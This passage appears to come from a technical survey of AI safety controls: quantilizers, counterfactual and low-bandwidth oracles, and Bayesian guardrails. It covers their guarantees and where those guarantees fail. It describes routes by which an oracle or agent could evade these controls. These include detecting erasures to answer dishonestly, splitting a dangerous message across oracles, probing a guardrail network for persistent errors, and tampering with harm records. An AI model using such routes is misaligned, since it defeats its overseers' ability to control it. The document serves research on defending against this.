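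Many developers use a similar method, *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model generates n answers and a scorer picks one. The system can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most n · D(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on harm as a 0.01-quantilizer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never returns an answer that the original model couldn't produce, but that the limit on how far it departs from the model disappears if n can grow without bound. If the highest-scoring answer is harmful and the model produces it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, best-of-100 returns it about 1 percent of the time and best-of-10,000 about 63 percent of the time.

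### Sampling step by step

An agent that quantilizes each action separately loses most of this protection. At each step, the probability of the chosen action, given the history, can be up to 1/q times its probability under D. These factors multiply over T steps, so the probability of a whole run, and the expected harm, can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.01, that factor is a million after three steps.

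The ten-coin game reaches this limit. Suppose the agent sees each coin before naming its bit and uses q = 1/2 each time. Under D, the two bits are equally likely, so the top half contains only the matching bit. The agent names the matching bit every time and always causes harm, although each choice is only twice as likely as under D. If it instead sampled from the top half of all ten-bit lists, it would cause harm with probability 2/1024.

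One reply is therefore to quantilize once, over whole plans or policies. The factor is then 1/q for a run of any length, but the agent achieves much less. Suppose there are 100 rounds and, under D, the scores in each round are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A 0.01-quantilizer that samples step by step averages 0.995 per round. One that samples from the top 1 percent of whole plans averages only about 0.58, compared with 0.5 under D, because few random plans do well in most rounds.

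Another reply assumes that the total cost is a sum of separate costs, each depending only on the action in its own round. Step-by-step sampling then raises the total by a factor of at most 1/q. But harm can depend on a combination of actions that are harmless individually. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and later runs the record as software. Each trade is ordinary, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program.

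Markov decision processes need a further change, because actions also affect which states come next. The agent can limit its visits to each state to at most a fixed multiple of the trusted policy's. If each state has its own cost, the expected total cost is at most that multiple of the trusted policy's, and linear programming can find the best policy within this limit in polynomial time. The bound doesn't cover costs that depend on a pattern across several states, unless the state records the pattern.

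### Trusted actions that do good and harm

The cost bound helps little if D already has a high expected cost, and MIRI's summary lists this among the weaknesses of quantilizers. Ordinary actions might have large good and bad effects that cancel on average, and a quantilizer can keep the bad effects while losing the good ones.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) models the agent's true performance as its score plus an unknown term whose average under D is at least −k. If this term is never positive, it lowers the quantilizer's expected performance by at most k/q. If it can be as high as b > 0, the maximum loss grows by b(1 − q)/q. In the example with 10,000 actions, suppose the unknown term is −99 for the 100 best-scoring actions and +1 for the other 9,900. The quantilizer then always loses 99, even though the average under D is zero. With no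 upper limit on b, there is no guarantee, and imitating D is the only safe choice.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. Agents that maximized the score did badly on the real task in all three, and quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in a hopping robot task, clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations. In the pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee assumes that the agent can sample from D exactly, while Carey's agents learned from a limited number of demonstrations. The pinball data had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1 percent consists of about four.

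### Rewarding only unread answers

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would get its readers to release it.

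Their *counterfactual oracle* earns nothing from such an answer. With a small probability, an event E called an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and the operators shut it down before reading its answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer, and h everything the oracle observes before answering. The score S(F, o) comes from a *proper scoring rule*, such as −(F − o)², which has its highest expected value when o is the expected value of F. The argument has four steps:

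1. The reward is zero without an erasure, so the expected reward is P(E | h, o) · E[S(F, o) | E, h, o].
2. The answer doesn't affect whether an erasure happens, so P(E | h, o) = P(E | h).
3. If an erasure happens, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect F.
4. If P(E | h) is positive, the answer with the highest expected reward is therefore E[F | E, h], the honest forecast for a world in which nobody reads it.

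So for every history h, no answer has a higher expected reward than this forecast. This result concerns the oracle's incentives and doesn't limit the probability of harm, since an honest forecast can still lead its readers to make a bad decision.

The second step is easy to violate. With the rule −(F − o)², a perfect answer scores zero and any error scores below zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so. The third step fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scorer, or if the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. In the second case, the first oracle would forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out both cases and also require that the oracle's reward doesn't depend on later questions.

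### An oracle that can detect erasures

The fourth step requires P(E | h) to be positive for every history. Suppose erasures happen 1 percent of the time, and the system unplugs a network cable before each one. An oracle that notices this can answer honestly when the cable is out and arbitrarily when it is in, and still earn exactly as much as one that is always honest. People read about 990 of every 1,000 answers, and the argument doesn't constrain any of those.

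Weaker clues also matter. If something the oracle observes lowers the chance of an erasure from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, a perfect maximizer still gives the honest forecast. But the advantage of doing so is a thousand times smaller, so a small flaw in training could outweigh it. A clue can also distort the forecast. If erasures happen mainly on quiet trading days, the oracle learns to forecast quiet days.

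Both problems disappear if the erasure is independent of everything the oracle observes before answering and of everything else that affects F. As in the first section, this independence must hold for all the observations taken together. The simplest way to ensure this is to record the answer and then draw the erasure from fresh physical randomness. A pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed could be persistent randomness, since a capable oracle might work out the seed from earlier erasures.

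The oracle therefore learns only from answers nobody reads, and the answers people do read are new cases. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a 2019 post whose title equates counterfactual oracles with supervised learning on randomly selected episodes. Random selection makes the read and unread cases alike, but an oracle that can tell them apart may treat them differently. In the design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so there are no physical erasures to detect. Its forecasts then depend on that model being right about a world in which nobody reads them.

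### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even an honest counterfactual forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, a company's profit is a fixed number. If people do read it, the profit is 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 when people read it. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read.

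Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read it. An alternative is a *self-consistent* answer, which stays correct after people read it. For the company above, this is 10.5, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5.

But some questions have several self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. Answers of 10 percent and 90 percent would both come true, because the first discourages investors and the second encourages them. Both have the same expected error under squared-error scoring, so the score doesn't determine which outcome the oracle brings about. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report the smallest set of values C such that the results of announcing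 C or any part of it are exactly the values in C. Such a set always exists, and the rule leaves the oracle no choice about what to report. For the company's profit, if readers react to a range as they would to some value within it, the smallest such range runs from 6, the profit without a forecast, to 10.5.

Another option is to change the scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) looks for rules under which the best-scoring report is close to a self-consistent one, but finds that the rules can't bring the two arbitrarily close when there are more than two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

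For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that someone who asks about future dangers hopes people will act on the answer and prove it wrong. But the forecast still has to come from real cases. To learn whether a medical treatment works, the operators must carry it out even when an erasure hides the oracle's advice.

For questions like this, Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read these answers, so safety depends on the list instead of a random event. But messages that are safe individually may not be safe in sequence. Even if every five-bit message is harmless, two of them together form one of 1,024 ten-bit messages, which nobody has checked. Two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message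 if neither receives its reward until people have read both halves.

### The worst plausible theory

A guardrail could try to estimate each action's risk directly, but that risk depends on which theory of the world is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a countable list of theories, each with a prior weight. Every theory gives probabilities for future observations and for harm after each possible action. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the theories that predicted them well, which gives each theory a *posterior* weight.

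The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It counts a theory as plausible if the theory's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold.

Suppose there are four theories, α is 0.009 and the threshold is 5 percent:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Plausible? |
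|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 8% | 2% | Yes |
| C | 1.95% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.05% | 100% | No |

The weighted average risk is about 0.9 percent, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail rejects it because of theory C.

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. Proposition 4.5 of the paper requires α to be less than δw, and then guarantees that

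With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of action x at time t is at most the highest risk under any plausible theory, simultaneously for all t and all x.

Both "for all t" and "for all actions" are inside the probability, so the guarantee still holds if the agent chooses its action after studying the data, the posterior weights and the guardrail's estimates. In the example, the guarantee holds with δ = 0.05 if the true theory had a prior weight of at least 20 percent.

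### Why the true theory stays plausible

The random element here is the stream of observations, and the danger is that misleading data could make the true theory look implausible. Let W_t be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory at time t. For the next observation z, let p*(z) be its probability under the true theory and m(z) its average probability under all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule gives

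W_{t+1} = W_t · m(z)/p*(z).

When we average over z using the true probabilities p*(z), the factor p*(z) cancels, leaving W_t times the sum of m(z) over the observations that can occur. That sum is at most 1, so the expected value of W_{t+1} given any history is at most W_t.

W_t starts at 1/w, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory therefore stays above δw at all times. Since α is smaller than δw, the true theory then always remains plausible, and the highest risk among the plausible theories is at least the true risk. This last inequality holds for every action, so the agent can't evade the bound by choosing its action after seeing the data.

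The agent's earlier actions also influence the data. Bengio and colleagues handle this by letting each theory describe the agent's behavior as well as the environment. If every theory contains the agent's actual policy, the probabilities of its actions appear in both m(z) and p*(z) and cancel. The proof then works for any policy, so the result is a policy guarantee. But if the theories describe an old agent and the developers install a new one, the true theory may no longer be on the list. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses theories that predict only what follows each action, and one of its central lemmas is stated for any policy.

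Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It holds only after some unknown number of observations, and an agent that adjusts its actions to what it has learned generally doesn't produce such data.

### From one action to a whole run

The guarantee applies to the estimated risk of each action, and these risks can add up, as they can with shields. At 10 percent per action, 25 actions have about a 93 percent chance of causing harm. If the guardrail allows only actions with an estimated risk of at most C, the probability of harm over T actions is at most δ + T · C, because either the true theory drops out of the plausible set or each action's true risk is at most C given the history. For 25 actions with C = 0.1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the bound is 7.5 percent.

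To test the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. Rewards depend on an unknown list of ten bits, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories, and α has to be below about 0.00005 for δ = 0.05. With very small values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With values close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10 percent, which is consistent with the calculation for 25 actions.

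### Remaining assumptions

The proof requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it is missing. The two theories on the list give a coin a 40 or 60 percent chance of landing heads, but the coin is fair. The posterior then swings between the two theories forever, at times putting almost all its weight on one and later on the other.

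The theorem holds even if the true theory's prior weight is tiny, as long as it is positive, but a tiny weight makes the guardrail very cautious. If the prior weight is one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below 5 · 10⁻⁸, so even theories with tiny posterior weights can lead the guardrail to block an action. The bound on the true theory's weight can't be improved in general, because Bengio and colleagues construct cases in which that weight falls almost as low as the bound allows.

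The theories must also represent harm correctly. One theory may predict when harm happens while a rival predicts when the system *records* harm. As long as the recording works, no data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, both are likely to remain plausible. The guardrail can then reject a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm. After successful tampering, the data would favor the wrong theory.

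Finally, the theorem assumes exact posterior weights, which nobody can compute for realistic lists of theories. A neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. These errors stay fixed after training, so they are persistent randomness that the agent can explore by proposing actions and seeing which ones pass.

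Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyze how such a network might become dangerous. Their design builds on the non-agentic "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They train a predictor on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers never influence its training. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that their training does not directly push toward those few. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

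Their theorem measures harm by the exact Bayesian posterior, which may be wrong about the world. It also leaves out harm from the predictor's honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A separate agent that uses the predictor as its guardrail could search for those mistakes and combine them. To rule this out for every agent, the designers would need to bound the chance that the predictor passes even one unsafe action, which is the condition Wan and colleagues derived for runtime checkers.
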